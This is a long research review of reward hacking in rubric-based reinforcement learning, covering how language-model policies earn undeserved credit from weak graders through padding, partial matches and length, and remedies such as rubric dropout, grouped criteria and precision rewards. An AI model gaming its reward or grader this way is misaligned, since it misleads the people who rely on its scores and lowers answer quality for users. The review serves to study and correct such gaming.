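The panel's average score mostly leveled off under the weak grader. In medicine, it rose from 24.6% before training to 37.9% at step 250 and was 36.0% at step 450. In science, it went from 30.2% to 35.7% and then to 35.3%. GPT-4o-mini's own score was highest at or near the final checkpoint in both runs.

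The pattern was similar in a separate test on HealthBench, where GPT-4.1 applied the physicians' criteria. The policy trained against the weak grader peaked at 29.3% at step 200 and fell to 27.7% by step 450. The policy trained against the strong grader reached 31.9% at step 350 and stayed close to that. The scores in the paper's appendix imply that the first policy lost 19% of its earlier gain, although the text gives 25%.

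The problem also occurred with larger policies. When the researchers repeated the medical run under GPT-4o-mini with policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters, the exploitation rate again started near 39% and climbed by about 25 points. The panel gave the larger policies higher scores, and the largest one's score peaked at its last checkpoint, step 400, so the exploitation rate can rise even while a policy's answers are improving.

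### Fading gains and leftover noise

The exploitation rate could also rise without the grader crediting more bad answers. The policy writes a new answer at every checkpoint, so some criteria will flip from fail to pass by chance even if the policy hasn't changed. Real improvements account for much of the new credit early in training, but once they become rare, these chance flips make up most of it.

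Suppose that early in training, 60 units of new credit come from real improvements and 40 come from lucky flips. If the panel rejects 20% of the credit from improvements and 65% of the credit from flips, the exploitation rate is (12 + 26)/100, or 38%. If the real improvements then stop and the flips continue as before, the rate rises to 65%. These invented numbers give rates close to the medical result, even though the grader makes no more mistakes late in training than early on.

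The flat exploitation rates under the strong grader count against this explanation. In the medical run, the HealthBench score hardly moved after step 300, so real gains had largely run out there too, yet the exploitation rate did not rise. But this isn't conclusive. Before training, GPT-OSS-120B wrongly passed 4.8% of medical criteria, and GPT-4o-mini 10.3%. If the panel rejects the strong grader's lucky flips about as often as its other new credits, the rate will stay flat whether or not the gains run out.

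The average scores are better evidence. Chance flips go in both directions, so once a policy stops changing, criteria lose credit about as often as they gain it and the average stays level. GPT-4o-mini's average kept rising while the panel's did not, so GPT-4o-mini was giving more and more credit that the panel rejected. Fading gains may therefore exaggerate the rise in the exploitation rate, but they can't explain the widening gap between the two averages.

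*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) expresses this distinction as an equation in which the grader's score is the true reward plus a bias plus random noise. Reward hacking occurs when training increases the average bias. Researchers could find out how much chance contributes to the exploitation rate by sampling the same checkpoint twice and calculating the rate between the two sets of answers.

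Mahmoud and colleagues also devised a check that needs no judge. They show the policy the rubric, have it write ten answers to each prompt, and then calculate how probable those answers are with and without the rubric in view. The average difference per token is

$$\Delta = \text{mean}\left[\log p(\text{answer} \mid \text{prompt}) - \log p(\text{answer} \mid \text{prompt, rubric})\right].$$

This number is normally negative. It moves towards zero as the policy learns to write without the rubric what it would have written with it. Under the weak grader, it improved for part of training, then leveled off or reversed. Under the strong grader, it kept improving until the last checkpoint. In all four runs, its best value came within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score.

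Errors by the panel therefore can't fully explain why progress stalled under GPT-4o-mini. The check still relies on the rubric, so it can't show whether the answers improved in ways the rubric leaves out.

### What the graders let through

Across the four runs, the researchers collected 53,447 cases in which the training grader gave new credit and the whole panel rejected it. For each case, GPT-5.4 read the graders' explanations and wrote a sentence about what had gone wrong. A smaller model then sorted the sentences into three types.

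| Type of failure | Share | What the grader did |
|---|---|---|
| Partial credit for a compound criterion | 36.0% | Passed an answer that met only some of the requirements |
| Implicit content treated as explicit | 34.6% | Inferred a claim the answer never made, or accepted a claim without the required reason |
| Imprecise matching | 29.4% | Accepted a related concept, or a mention of the general topic |

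In the museum example, a grader would make the first kind of mistake if it passed "each from a different culture and period" when the cultures differed but two periods were the same. The grading prompt tells the grader to fail a criterion if any part is missing, so in the most common failure, the grader didn't follow this instruction.

GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these mistakes as GPT-OSS-120B, but the mix of types was almost the same for both graders, in both domains and throughout training. The policies seem to have gradually produced more answers of a kind that the grader already misjudged, whereas in the mathematics runs of Huang and colleagues, the policy suddenly began to submit bare brackets that the grader accepted.

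GPT-5.4 was also on the panel, so these categories describe the disagreements from the panel's perspective. A more generous reader might credit some of the implicit claims, although the panel matched expert graders better than GPT-4o-mini did on answers from older models.

### A larger fall on unfamiliar prompts

Yang and colleagues used the same weak grader but tested their policies on prompts and rubrics outside the training data. They trained Qwen3 models on medical prompts and tested them on HealthBench-Hard, a set of 1,000 HealthBench prompts. In a second series, they trained on science prompts and tested on 368 questions from ResearchQA, a benchmark of scholarly questions, after removing any that appeared in the training data. Every 20 training steps, GPT-4o-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded the same test answers.

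On HealthBench-Hard, both scores rose until the gold score peaked at 31.2% near step 240. The gold score then fell to about 28%, while the proxy score, given by GPT-4o-mini, kept rising to 72%. The gap between them widened by 15 points, from 29 to 44. The fall in the gold score explains only around 3 of those points, and the rise in the proxy score explains the rest.

The fall was much steeper on ResearchQA, where the gold score peaked at 67.5% near step 200 and dropped about 22 points, to 46%, by step 600. Policies of all three sizes declined in both domains. The late scores in the table are averages over steps 400 to 600.

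| Policy | Medical gold score, peak → late | Medical gap, late | Science gold score, peak → late | Science gap, late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | 31.2% → 28.2% | 40.3 points | 67.5% → 50.4% | 37.2 points |
| 4B | 27.9% → 23.2% | 46.9 points | 63.2% → 41.6% | 46.6 points |
| 1.7B | 19.8% → 16.3% | 50.0 points | 50.3% → 34.4% | 48.1 points |

Each peak is the highest of about 30 noisy evaluations, so the declines look somewhat larger than they are. This matters more for the medical declines of 3 to 5 points than for the science declines of 16 to 22.

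These falls are larger than those in the panel's scores in Mahmoud and colleagues' study, which drew its test and training prompts from the same collection. Unfamiliar prompts may have made the falls larger, but the two studies also used different policies and reference judges.

### How far agreement fell

Yang and colleagues published average scores for successive checkpoints, along with full counts of verdicts at step 600. The rate of disagreement between the training grader and the stronger judge can't be smaller than the gap between their average scores, so the averages set an upper limit on agreement. On HealthBench-Hard, agreement was at most about 71% when the gap was 29 points and at most about 56% when it was 44.

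Both limits are approximate because these scores are weighted and roughly a third of the criteria are penalties, so passing them lowers the score.

A lower ceiling on agreement doesn't prove that agreement fell. The 15-point widening guarantees a fall only if the initial underclaim was below 7.5%. Underclaim was 6.8% in Mahmoud and colleagues' medical comparison. If it started at a similar level here, agreement did fall, but perhaps by very little.

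The ResearchQA result is firmer because all its criteria have equal weight. At the gold score's peak, Claude passed about 67.5% of the criteria, so the share that GPT-4o-mini passed and Claude failed (overclaim) was at most about 32.5%. By step 600, overclaim was 43.4% and the reverse (underclaim) was only 0.1%, so the two judges agreed on 56.5% of the criteria. If underclaim was also close to zero at the peak, agreement fell by at least about 10 points.

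The 4-billion-parameter policy did worse, with the judges agreeing on 50.5% of its medical criteria and 45.9% of its science criteria at step 600. In science, GPT-4o-mini passed 92.2% of the criteria and Claude passed 38.1%. Two judges passing criteria at random at those rates would agree on 40%. By then, knowing that GPT-4o-mini had passed a criterion gave hardly any information about whether Claude would.

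### Answers cut off at the length limit

Late in the 8-billion-parameter science run, every answer was cut off at the maximum length. Claude can't credit material missing from an answer, so truncation may explain much of the 22-point fall. It might also help explain why the science scores fell so much further than the medical ones.

Even so, training had made the truncated answers worse. Yang and colleagues describe them as mostly repeated headings and placeholder lists, which fill the available space without adding much content. Truncation also can't explain why the judges disagreed, since both read the same unfinished text. GPT-4o-mini still passed 89.5% of the criteria, so the policy had little incentive to finish its answers. Generating answers from the same checkpoints with a higher length limit would show how much of the fall comes from the cutoff.

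Mahmoud and colleagues' medical run with GPT-4o-mini as the grader may have had the same problem. The starting model's answers averaged about 2,090 characters, and training against the weak grader made them 4.1 times as long, or about 8,600 characters. That is very roughly 1,700 to 2,100 tokens, and the limit in those runs was 2,000 tokens.

### Research plans of limited length

A training grader's scores can also diverge from a stronger judge's when answers have to stay short. Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025), in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, trained a model to write research plans of no more than 750 words. They took the research goals, and a ten-item rubric for each, from published papers. The model never saw the rubrics. The training grader was a frozen copy of the starting model, Qwen3-30B. It passed an item only if the relevant part of the plan satisfied seven general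 guidelines, such as being specific, well justified and economical with effort.

Claude Sonnet 4 graded the same plans using the same rubrics and guidelines. The two graders' scores started to diverge near step 120, as the training grader's score continued to climb. The researchers plot the scores as curves but don't give the size of the gap.

The graders list which guidelines each plan breaks, which shows what qualities they disagree about. The training grader's score for specificity kept improving after step 140, but Claude's did not. On cost and effort, the training grader's score improved during training while Claude's got worse. Goel and colleagues read plans from different stages and found that the later ones contained more superfluous detail, which they think may have misled the training grader. Even under a word limit, a policy can fill a plan with unnecessary steps.

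The researchers used Claude's scores to decide which checkpoint to keep. They chose step 100 for the main model, before the divergence. Twenty-five machine-learning experts then compared that checkpoint's plans with the starting model's on 100 research goals, and preferred the trained model's in 70% of judgments.

However, the experts disagreed with the training grader about cost and effort. When asked which plan was more feasible, with fewer unnecessary steps, they chose the trained model's plan only 36.4% of the time. This supports Claude's score on one of the points where the graders disagreed. The experts did not judge any later checkpoints, so they can't confirm that the plans stopped improving after step 120.

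### Training on a changing rubric

The judges can show that a policy is earning undeserved credit, but finding the cause requires changing the training. Yang and colleagues did so with rubric dropout, which leaves out a random 30% or 50% of the criteria at each training step. They reasoned that a policy can more easily learn a shortcut for satisfying a criterion if that criterion is rewarded at every step. The tests always used the full rubric and the same two judges.

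On ResearchQA, the 8-billion-parameter policies reached similar peaks with and without dropout. The gold score then fell by 21.5 points without dropout, 18.0 points with 30% dropout and 16.4 points with 50%. Since only the training differed, the result suggests that rewarding the same criteria at every step caused part of the decline, though most of it remained even with 50% dropout.

The medical evidence is weaker. The late gold score of the 8-billion-parameter policy was 28.2% without dropout and 30.1% with 50% dropout. The researchers ran one medical dropout setting twice with the 4-billion-parameter policy. Its late gold score was 26.2% in the first run, 3 points higher than without dropout, and 23.1% in the second, slightly lower than without it. The medical differences could therefore be due to chance. The 7-point difference in late gold scores on ResearchQA is harder to attribute to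 chance, although one repeated setting gives only a rough idea of how much runs vary.

Many rubrics also contain near-duplicates, such as two criteria that both ask for a step-by-step explanation. If dropout removes only one, the other still rewards the same behavior. When the researchers dropped similar criteria together, the late gold score was 0.8 to 2.8 points higher than with ordinary dropout in all six combinations of domain and policy size. However, the largest difference came from the setting with repeated runs, and comparing the two earlier runs would have reversed that difference.

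### Errors among the highest-scoring answers

The rubric may also be too crude to rank good answers. In *Chasing the Tail*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue that a grader's mistakes about the best answers do far more damage than its mistakes about the worst.

Their argument starts from the mathematical optimum of training with a KL penalty. An optimal policy multiplies the starting probability of each answer by $e^{r/\tau}$, where $r$ is the proxy reward and $\tau$ is the strength of the penalty, and then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. They assume that the gold rewards of the starting policy's answers are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and that the proxy rewards have the same spread but may put the answers in a different order. If $g(u)$ is the gold reward of an answer with proxy reward $u$, the trained policy's average gold reward is

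$$\frac{\int_0^1 g(u)\,e^{u/\tau}\,du}{\int_0^1 e^{u/\tau}\,du}.$$

The exponential gives most of the weight to answers with high proxy rewards, especially when the penalty is weak. The KL distance depends only on $\tau$, so graders can be compared at the same distance. The table applies the formula to three graders: a perfect one, one that reverses the order of the worst half of the answers, and one that reverses the order of the best half.

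| Penalty $\tau$ | KL distance | Perfect grader | Worst half reversed | Best half reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0 nats | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.4 | 0.23 nats | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.61 |
| 0.2 | 0.65 nats | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.63 |
| 0.1 | 1.30 nats | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| 0.02 | 2.91 nats | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.52 |

Both faulty graders misrank half of the starting policy's answers, so they would do equally badly on a test using those answers. Yet one trains a nearly perfect policy, while the other trains a policy that improves and then declines until it is hardly better than when it started. This helps explain why accuracy on ordinary answers was a poor guide in the experiments by Liu and colleagues and by Huang and colleagues.

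In the model, two answers of equal quality always get the same proxy reward, but real graders may score them differently. Huang and colleagues' verifier sometimes gave full marks to a bare bracket, one of the worst possible answers to a mathematics problem. So a grader has to keep bad answers out of the top group as well as rank the good ones correctly.

Zhang and colleagues then tested rubrics on pairs of real answers. GPT-4.1 wrote the rubrics and GPT-4.1-mini applied them. The gold judge was also GPT-4.1, but it compared the answers without seeing the rubric, so the two judges differed in method as well as model. With rubrics written from the prompt alone, GPT-4.1-mini picked the gold judge's preferred answer in 66.2% of pairs from a weaker model and 40.3% of pairs from a stronger one.

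The second figure is below 50% because the researchers counted ties as errors, and good answers often tie by meeting the same criteria. In one medical example, two answers about a dangerous blood clot near the brain both scored 18 out of 20. A revised rubric separated them partly by giving credit for urgent imaging to confirm the diagnosis, which only one answer mentioned. A tie is a milder failure than a wrong preference because it doesn't push the policy toward either answer.

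To improve the rubrics, the researchers had GPT-4.1 compare pairs of excellent answers and add criteria that distinguished them. Using four varied pairs for each prompt raised accuracy on the stronger model's answers from 40.3% to 47.9%.

They also trained policies for longer on health and finance prompts. With the original rubrics, or rubrics revised using a single pair, the policies' win rates and benchmark scores peaked early and then fell rapidly. With rubrics revised using several varied pairs, the decline didn't appear until late in training. The researchers published these results as curves, so the exact steps at which the declines began are unknown. GPT-4.1-mini was the training grader in every run, so the delay came from the change in rubric rather than a better grader.

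*RubricArmor* (2026) also tries to repair rubrics before training begins. A more accurate grader can't make up for what the rubric leaves out. This may be why judges who saw no rubric preferred the starting model's medical answers even to those of the policy that Mahmoud and colleagues trained with GPT-OSS-120B as the grader.

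## Expert criteria held out from training, and judgments without a rubric

Mahmoud and colleagues had their panel of three frontier models compare answers from the starting model and the final checkpoint on 500 medical prompts, once with the rubric and once without it. The panel preferred the final checkpoint's answer on 85.8% of prompts when it had the rubric, but preferred the starting model's answer on 78.4% when it didn't. A weak grader's mistakes can't explain this reversal, because the panel itself applied the rubric.

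### The same judges with and without a rubric

Excluding ties, the two methods picked the same answer on only 120 of 432 prompts (27.8%). The rubric-free judgment favored the starting model in 86% of the cases where the rubric did too, and in 82% of the cases where the rubric favored the trained policy. The two verdicts therefore seem almost unrelated, and the low agreement probably doesn't mean that the rubric systematically favored the worse answer.

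In the rubric-free comparison, the judges also rated each answer from 1 to 7 on several qualities. The table includes a repeat run on HealthBench prompts.

| Quality | Starting model | Change after training | Change on HealthBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | +1.07 | +0.84 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | −0.85 | −0.42 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | −2.91 | −1.38 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | −1.10 | −0.27 |
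| Safety | 5.76 | −0.15 | +0.03 |
| Overall | 4.91 | −1.02 | −0.24 |

The judges had no rubric, but their prompt listed the five specific qualities and included instructions to count false claims and to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, accurate answer. These instructions favor short answers, so a different prompt might have produced a smaller reversal.

The reversal was weaker on HealthBench. Excluding ties, the rubric favored the trained policy on 68% of prompts, while the rubric-free judgment favored the starting model on 57%.

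Quality fell less when the training grader was stronger. In scores from GPT-5.4, a member of the panel, overall quality in medicine fell by 2.26 points with GPT-4o-mini as the grader and by 0.95 with GPT-OSS-120B. In science, it fell by 1.65 and 0.31 points, respectively. Even in the science run with the stronger grader, the trained policy won only 37.6% of rubric-free comparisons with its starting model.

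Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Eat Your Precision*, found an even stronger reversal in medicine. They trained the same starting model with a newer grader, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, and had GPT-5.4 compare the answers using Mahmoud and colleagues' rubric-free prompt. Training raised the share of medical rubrics satisfied from 22.6% to 35.7%, yet the trained policy won only 3.1% of comparisons with the starting model, and 7.1% on HealthBench. A policy trained on science prompts won 38.6% on similar prompts and 16.1% on ResearchQA. The reversal therefore doesn't depend on one grader, but both studies used the same rubric collection and judge instructions.

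### Rubrics that mostly reward additions

That collection is RubricHub, a public dataset of rubrics written by language models. Mahmoud and colleagues had a language model classify 12,956 of its criteria. Criteria that reward the presence of something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a format, carried 90.2% of the weight, while those that penalize faults, such as false statements or invented details, carried 8.6%. HealthBench is more balanced, at 76.1% and 22.5%, which may be one reason the reversal was weaker there.

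During the medical run, the share of presence criteria that the policy satisfied rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of fault criteria it satisfied fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The largest rise, from 25.6% to 60.4%, was in criteria for safety disclaimers, which a policy can often satisfy with a stock sentence.

The reward's weights did little to discourage faults. The improvement on presence criteria was worth about 13.4 points of reward. If the policy had gone on to fail every fault criterion, it would have lost only about 4.4 points.

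Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that penalties missing from the rubric caused the reversal. It is fairly easy to list the facts a good answer should contain, but much harder to list all the ways an answer can be misleading or bloated. They present this as a correlation, however, because they didn't train any policies using a rubric with more penalties.

### Physicians' criteria that training never used

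*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) replaces the rubric-free judgment with criteria written by physicians. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on medical prompts from RubricHub for 300 steps. The reward was the usual weighted sum of criteria, with Doubao-mini as the grader. They repeated the run three times. DeepSeek-V4-Pro then scored answers to HealthBench prompts in two ways.

One score, which the researchers call coverage, uses the criteria physicians wrote for each conversation. The other, appropriateness, uses HealthBench's 34 consensus criteria, which test whether the answer gets the main decision right for the user, for example by clearly stating an emergency referral.

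Coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1, while appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. For a larger policy, Qwen3-8B, appropriateness also fell by more than half, from 62.5 to 29.5. The training reward included neither set of criteria. The researchers treat coverage as the proxy because its criteria are the kind of checklist the policy trained on.

In one HealthBench case, the user writes only "My baby has a fever." The trained policy replied with 10,890 characters and failed both consensus criteria. One of them penalizes an emergency referral so wordy or indirect that it could distract the user from seeking care. Under that criterion, a longer answer can score worse even if everything in it is true.

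To find out when the decline began, the researchers trained the 4-billion-parameter policy again, saving a checkpoint every 50 steps. Average appropriateness fell from 55.8 to 35.9 by step 50 and to 23.8 by step 300, so about 62% of the decline had happened by the first checkpoint. Yang and colleagues' medical gold score peaked much later, but it came from the same checklists as the proxy score, so it could not have revealed an early loss of the qualities the consensus criteria measure.

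### Agreement on the physicians' criteria

The researchers also compared DeepSeek-V4-Pro with Doubao-lite, a model from the same family as the training grader, on about 8,000 judgments for each policy. On the untrained model's answers, Doubao-lite passed a consensus criterion that DeepSeek failed in 27.5% of all judgments. This overclaim rate was 46.2%, 44.3% and 44.1% for the trained policies from the three runs.

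Subtracting the gap between the judges' average scores from the overclaim gives an estimate of the underclaim. For appropriateness, Doubao-lite gave the untrained model 78.0 and DeepSeek 54.1, a gap of 23.9 points, which leaves an underclaim of about 3.6%. The same calculation gives about 1% for the trained policies. Agreement therefore fell from roughly 69% to 54%. These figures are approximate because they mix weighted and unweighted shares.

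Agreement between the two judges fell because the answers failed more criteria after training, while Doubao-lite missed about the same proportion of failures. DeepSeek marked about 46% of the criteria as failed before training and about 74% after, and Doubao-lite passed about 60% of those failures both times. The fall in agreement therefore doesn't show that the policy had learned new ways to exploit Doubao-lite.

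When given criteria different from those used in training, even Doubao-lite, a model related to the training grader, scored the trained policies 8.2 points lower on appropriateness than the untrained model.

### Missing penalties or interchangeable credit

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes the problem more to the weighted sum than to the criteria. An answer can miss the one decision that matters and make up the lost points on easier items. For example, a reminder to drink water can earn the same reward as a correct referral, even though the referral may require medical reasoning and the reminder requires almost none.

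This explanation and the missing-penalty one both concern the rubric reward, not the grader's mistakes. *MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026), by contrast, describes grader mistakes. In that paper, GPT-4o-mini still passed 82% of criteria after another model had deleted the content they required.

One way to limit such trading is to put related criteria into a group that earns credit only if an answer satisfies all of them. Let $p_i$ be the probability that the policy satisfies criterion $i$, and let $W$ be the group's share of the total weight. If the criteria are independent, the expected reward changes with $p_i$ at the rate

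$$\frac{\partial\,\mathbb{E}[R]}{\partial p_i} = W\prod_{j\neq i}p_j,$$

where the product runs over the other criteria in the group. Under a sum, the rate is simply the criterion's own share of the weight.

Suppose a group has three criteria, each with 10% of the total weight. The policy lists common causes 90% of the time, recommends fluids 90% of the time, and gives the right referral 20% of the time. If the criteria are summed, raising any of these rates by 10 percentage points adds 1 point of reward. If they are grouped, the same increase adds 2.4 points for the referral and 0.5 for either of the others. Grouping therefore creates a much stronger incentive to improve the criterion the policy usually misses.

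Other researchers have objected to plain sums. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) proposes a reward that drops to zero when an answer fails an essential criterion. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (2026) points out that a sum ignores dependencies among criteria.

### Changing only how the criteria combine

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* tested its explanation by changing how the criteria produced a reward while keeping their wording the same. DeepSeek-V4-Pro had sorted each rubric's criteria into two to five groups. For example, it sorted 32 criteria about pain after a car accident into groups on recognizing an emergency, explaining possible causes, describing the tests to expect and communicating clearly. In one version of the reward, the grader credited a group only if the answer met every criterion in it. In another, the grader read the whole rubric and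 gave a single score from 1 to 10.

The full method, ProRubric, also rewrites each group as a short description with a clause stating what would make an answer fail. All results in the table are for the 4-billion-parameter policy, with DeepSeek as the judge.

| Training reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Same criteria, grouped | 34.9 | 33.8 |
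| Same criteria, one overall score | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| Weighted sum plus an appropriateness criterion | 34.2 | 33.7 |
| ProRubric plus the same criterion | 43.1 | 35.3 |

Grouping recovered 8.9 of the 28.1 points of appropriateness lost under the weighted sum, or about a third. The single overall score recovered 10.7 points, or 38%. The effect of grouping is unlikely to be chance, because the worst run with grouping scored 31.9, higher than the best run with a weighted sum, which scored 28.4. When GPT-5.6-luna was the judge instead, the gain from grouping was 7.9 points.

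The grouping result is the cleaner of the two tests. A grader that gives one overall score may also penalize rambling or unclear advice that no criterion mentions, which could explain some of that version's gain.

How the criteria are combined clearly matters, but the paper's claim that the medical criteria are not to blame is too strong, because about two-thirds of the loss remained after grouping. The researchers note that ProRubric still sums its groups' scores, so a policy can still raise its score by adding material.

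A KL penalty didn't preserve appropriateness without limiting coverage. With a coefficient of 0.005, the weighted sum still led to an appropriateness score of 25.8. A coefficient of 0.04 restored the score to 49.3, but coverage reached only 28.4 because the policy had learned little.

The researchers also trained a model to imitate example answers from RubricHub, each chosen as the best of six by rubric score. This model scored 66.3 on appropriateness, higher than the untrained model. Light selection with a rubric therefore doesn't always make answers worse, although the gain may have come from examples that were better than anything the small model could write.

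### Adding the missing penalties

If missing penalties are part of the problem, adding them should help even when the reward is a weighted sum. The researchers added to every rubric a requirement that the answer address the question, stay in scope and suit the person asking. Appropriateness under the weighted sum rose from 26.0 to 34.2, nearly as much as it had with grouping.

Adding the same criterion to ProRubric raised appropriateness to 43.1, which is 17.1 points above the weighted sum. Alone, ProRubric added 10.8 points and the new criterion added 8.2, which sum to 19.0. The combined gain is almost as large, so the two changes seem to fix mostly different problems. But the new criterion covers nearly the same thing as the physicians' criteria, so adding it is a less independent test than grouping. The new criterion also made up between a sixth and a third of each rubric's total weight.

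Reweighting the existing criteria didn't help. The researchers tripled the weight of critical items, gave duplicates and formatting no weight, and turned credit for needless tests into a penalty. Appropriateness was 25.3, slightly lower than before.

Ryu and colleagues also had little success when they added penalties to a summed score. They added two general criteria to each medical rubric, one requiring every part of the answer to be necessary and the other requiring every claim to be correct. The trained policy's win rate against the starting model rose only from 3.1% to 4.3%. Giving more weight to the existing fault criteria raised it to 8.5%.

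Necessity and correctness worked much better when the grader checked them sentence by sentence. Ryu and colleagues define precision $P$ as the share of sentences that are both necessary and correct, and combine it with rubric coverage $C$ in a harmonic mean:

$$R = \frac{2PC}{P+C}.$$

The win rate rose to 44.0%. It reached 68.0% when the grader judged necessity more carefully, by matching each sentence to the criteria it helps to satisfy and giving less credit to repetition. Coverage was 32.5%, only about 3 points lower than with the standard reward.

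A pass/fail criterion can't penalize an answer further once the answer has failed it. Suppose an answer has 20 sentences, 10 of them needless, and satisfies 40% of the rubric. It already fails a criterion against padding, so adding 20 more needless sentences doesn't change that result. Under the sentence-by-sentence reward, the added sentences cut precision from 50% to 25% and the reward from 0.44 to 0.31.

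Measuring padding in every sentence and giving it a large share of the reward seems to have limited it more than the harmonic mean did. When Ryu and colleagues used a plain average instead of the harmonic mean, precision was slightly higher, at 55.3% compared with 53.2%, but coverage fell from 32.5% to 26.2%. Policies could trade coverage for precision under the average, so the harmonic mean mainly protected coverage.

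### Differences among domains and judges

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* also trained separate policies for science, dialogue and writing. No physicians' criteria exist for these domains, so DeepSeek scored answers in all four domains on whether they put the main request first, suited the user's situation, left out unnecessary material and separated supported claims from uncertain ones.

DeepSeek and GPT-5.6-luna also compared pairs of answers without a rubric. Their percentages in the table exclude ties and pairs where the verdict changed when the order of the answers was reversed.

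| Domain | Change in score on the four criteria | DeepSeek prefers untrained model | GPT-5.6-luna prefers untrained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | −28.9 | 65.7% | 93.6% |
| Science | −11.2 | 1.2% | 90.3% |
| Dialogue | −7.1 | 24.3% | 44.9% |
| Writing | +16.0 | 0.0% | 1.4% |

Training with a weighted sum therefore doesn't always make answers worse. The researchers leave open why writing improved. The rubrics also differed by subject. Science rubrics had about 7.5 criteria per question, some with negative weights, while those in the other domains had 27 to 32, all weighted positively. With only four domains, the study can't separate the effect of the subject from that of the rubric.

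The benefit of regrouping also varied by domain. In dialogue, grouping the unchanged criteria raised one policy's score from 38.2 to 45.9, about the same as the untrained model's 45.6. In science, no method that kept the criteria's wording recovered more than 3.2 points of the loss. ProRubric, which rewrote the groups, recovered 7.5 points on average.

The two judges disagreed most about science. DeepSeek preferred the trained policy in 262 of 300 pairs and the untrained model in 3, while GPT-5.6-luna preferred the trained policy in 15 and the untrained model in 151. Yet the scores DeepSeek gave on the four criteria had fallen by 12 to 13 points on the same prompts, mostly because the trained policy included needless material. When comparing pairs, DeepSeek evidently gave more weight to the answers' greater completeness than to their extra length, and GPT-5.6-luna did not.

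The wording of the judge's instructions can matter as much as the choice of judge. Ryu and colleagues trained one policy with a list of faults to avoid for each medical prompt. It won 20.7% of comparisons with the starting model under Mahmoud and colleagues' instructions and 88.6% under instructions from another study. They didn't report results under the second set for the policy trained on the standard reward, so the wording may also partly explain that policy's 3.1% win rate. However, the medical reversal doesn't depend on one set of instructions alone. The judges in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* had different instructions and still preferred the untrained model, although those instructions also counted unnecessary length against an answer.

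## Experiments that isolate the response features responsible

Trained policies often write much longer answers, which also tend to mention more items, repeat themselves and include more reassuring phrases, so length is only one possible cause of the decline in quality. Because these features can increase together, observing the increases doesn't show which one raised the training grader's score or lowered the gold score. To find out, researchers have rewarded one feature on its own, removed it from the grader's training data, or edited it into finished answers.

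### How much of the reward comes from length

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained 7-billion-parameter policies against reward models on three datasets. WebGPT contains human preferences between long answers to questions, Stack contains technical answers ranked by upvotes, and RLCD contains conversations in which a language model deliberately wrote good and bad replies. Training lengthened the average answer from 100 to 230 tokens on WebGPT, from 203 to 257 on Stack and from 59 to 94 on RLCD.

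The researchers sorted the answers into 20-token length bands and compared the average reward before and after training within each band. If training had done nothing but lengthen the answers, these averages would not have changed. They also trained policies with no reward model at all, using only the formula

$$R = 1 - \left|\frac{\text{length}}{L} - 1\right|,$$

where $L$ is a target length. An answer of exactly $L$ tokens earns 1, and an answer half as long earns 0.5. Simulated annotators, built from OpenAI models, then compared the policies' answers with the starting model's.

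| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of reward gain within length bands | 2.0% | 53.4% | 27.2% |
| Win rate, learned reward model | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate, length-only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |
| Win rate, longest of 8 untrained answers | 48% | 57% | 52% |

The 2% figure is uncertain because few WebGPT answers from before and after training were similar in length. With a stronger KL penalty, which kept the lengths closer together, the share was 15%. Either way, longer answers accounted for most of the gain on WebGPT and RLCD.

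The length-only policies did about as well as the policies trained with a reward model. The last row suggests that the simulated annotators' preference for long answers is at most part of the explanation. On WebGPT, the longest of eight untrained answers averaged 141 tokens and won 48% of comparisons, while the length-trained policy averaged 118 tokens and won 56%. Rewarding length evidently changed the content too. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the KL penalty discouraged repetitive filler, which left descriptive detail as the easier way to write more.

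They also tried to remove the length bias from the reward model by discarding training comparisons until, for each size of length difference, the longer and shorter answers won equally often. On Stack, this cut the correlation between reward and length from 0.55 to −0.09. The policy trained against the new reward model wrote 148 tokens on average, fewer than the starting model, and the annotators preferred its answers to the standard policy's 57% of the time.

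The same treatment failed on the other datasets. On WebGPT, the reward model's accuracy fell to 52.6%, so it had learned little besides length. On RLCD, the correlation with length fell only from 0.67 to 0.62, even though the data were balanced.

### Length, repetition and relevance

A length reward can also stop helping if training continues. In *Rethinking the Role of Proxy Rewards in Language Model Alignment*, Kim and Seo (2024) trained 7-billion-parameter policies for up to 5,000 steps with simple formulas as the reward. Every 500 steps, they scored answers to 805 prompts with both the formula and a gold judge, StarlingRM-34B, which is a large reward model trained on AI feedback.

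When the reward was just the number of words, the gold score rose for the first 1,000 to 1,500 steps and then fell. Kim and Seo think Singhal and colleagues saw only the benefit because they trained for at most 400 steps. Singhal and colleagues' formula also stopped rewarding words beyond a target length, while Kim and Seo's had no upper limit.

Kim and Seo then multiplied the word count by the share of three-word sequences that were unique, to penalize repetition. Next, they also multiplied by a measure of the answer's relevance to the question. For questions with a definite answer, such as how many films a series has, the final version ignored length and rewarded similarity to a reference answer instead.

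| Reward formula | Rank correlation with gold, Anthropic prompts | Rank correlation with gold, AlpacaFarm prompts | Tokens per answer, Anthropic-trained policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | −0.66 | −0.58 | 351 |
| Length × non-repetition | 0.05 | 0.63 | 285 |
| Length × non-repetition × relevance | 0.86 | 0.86 | 305 |
| As above, with the rule for definite answers | 0.99 | 0.97 | 243 |

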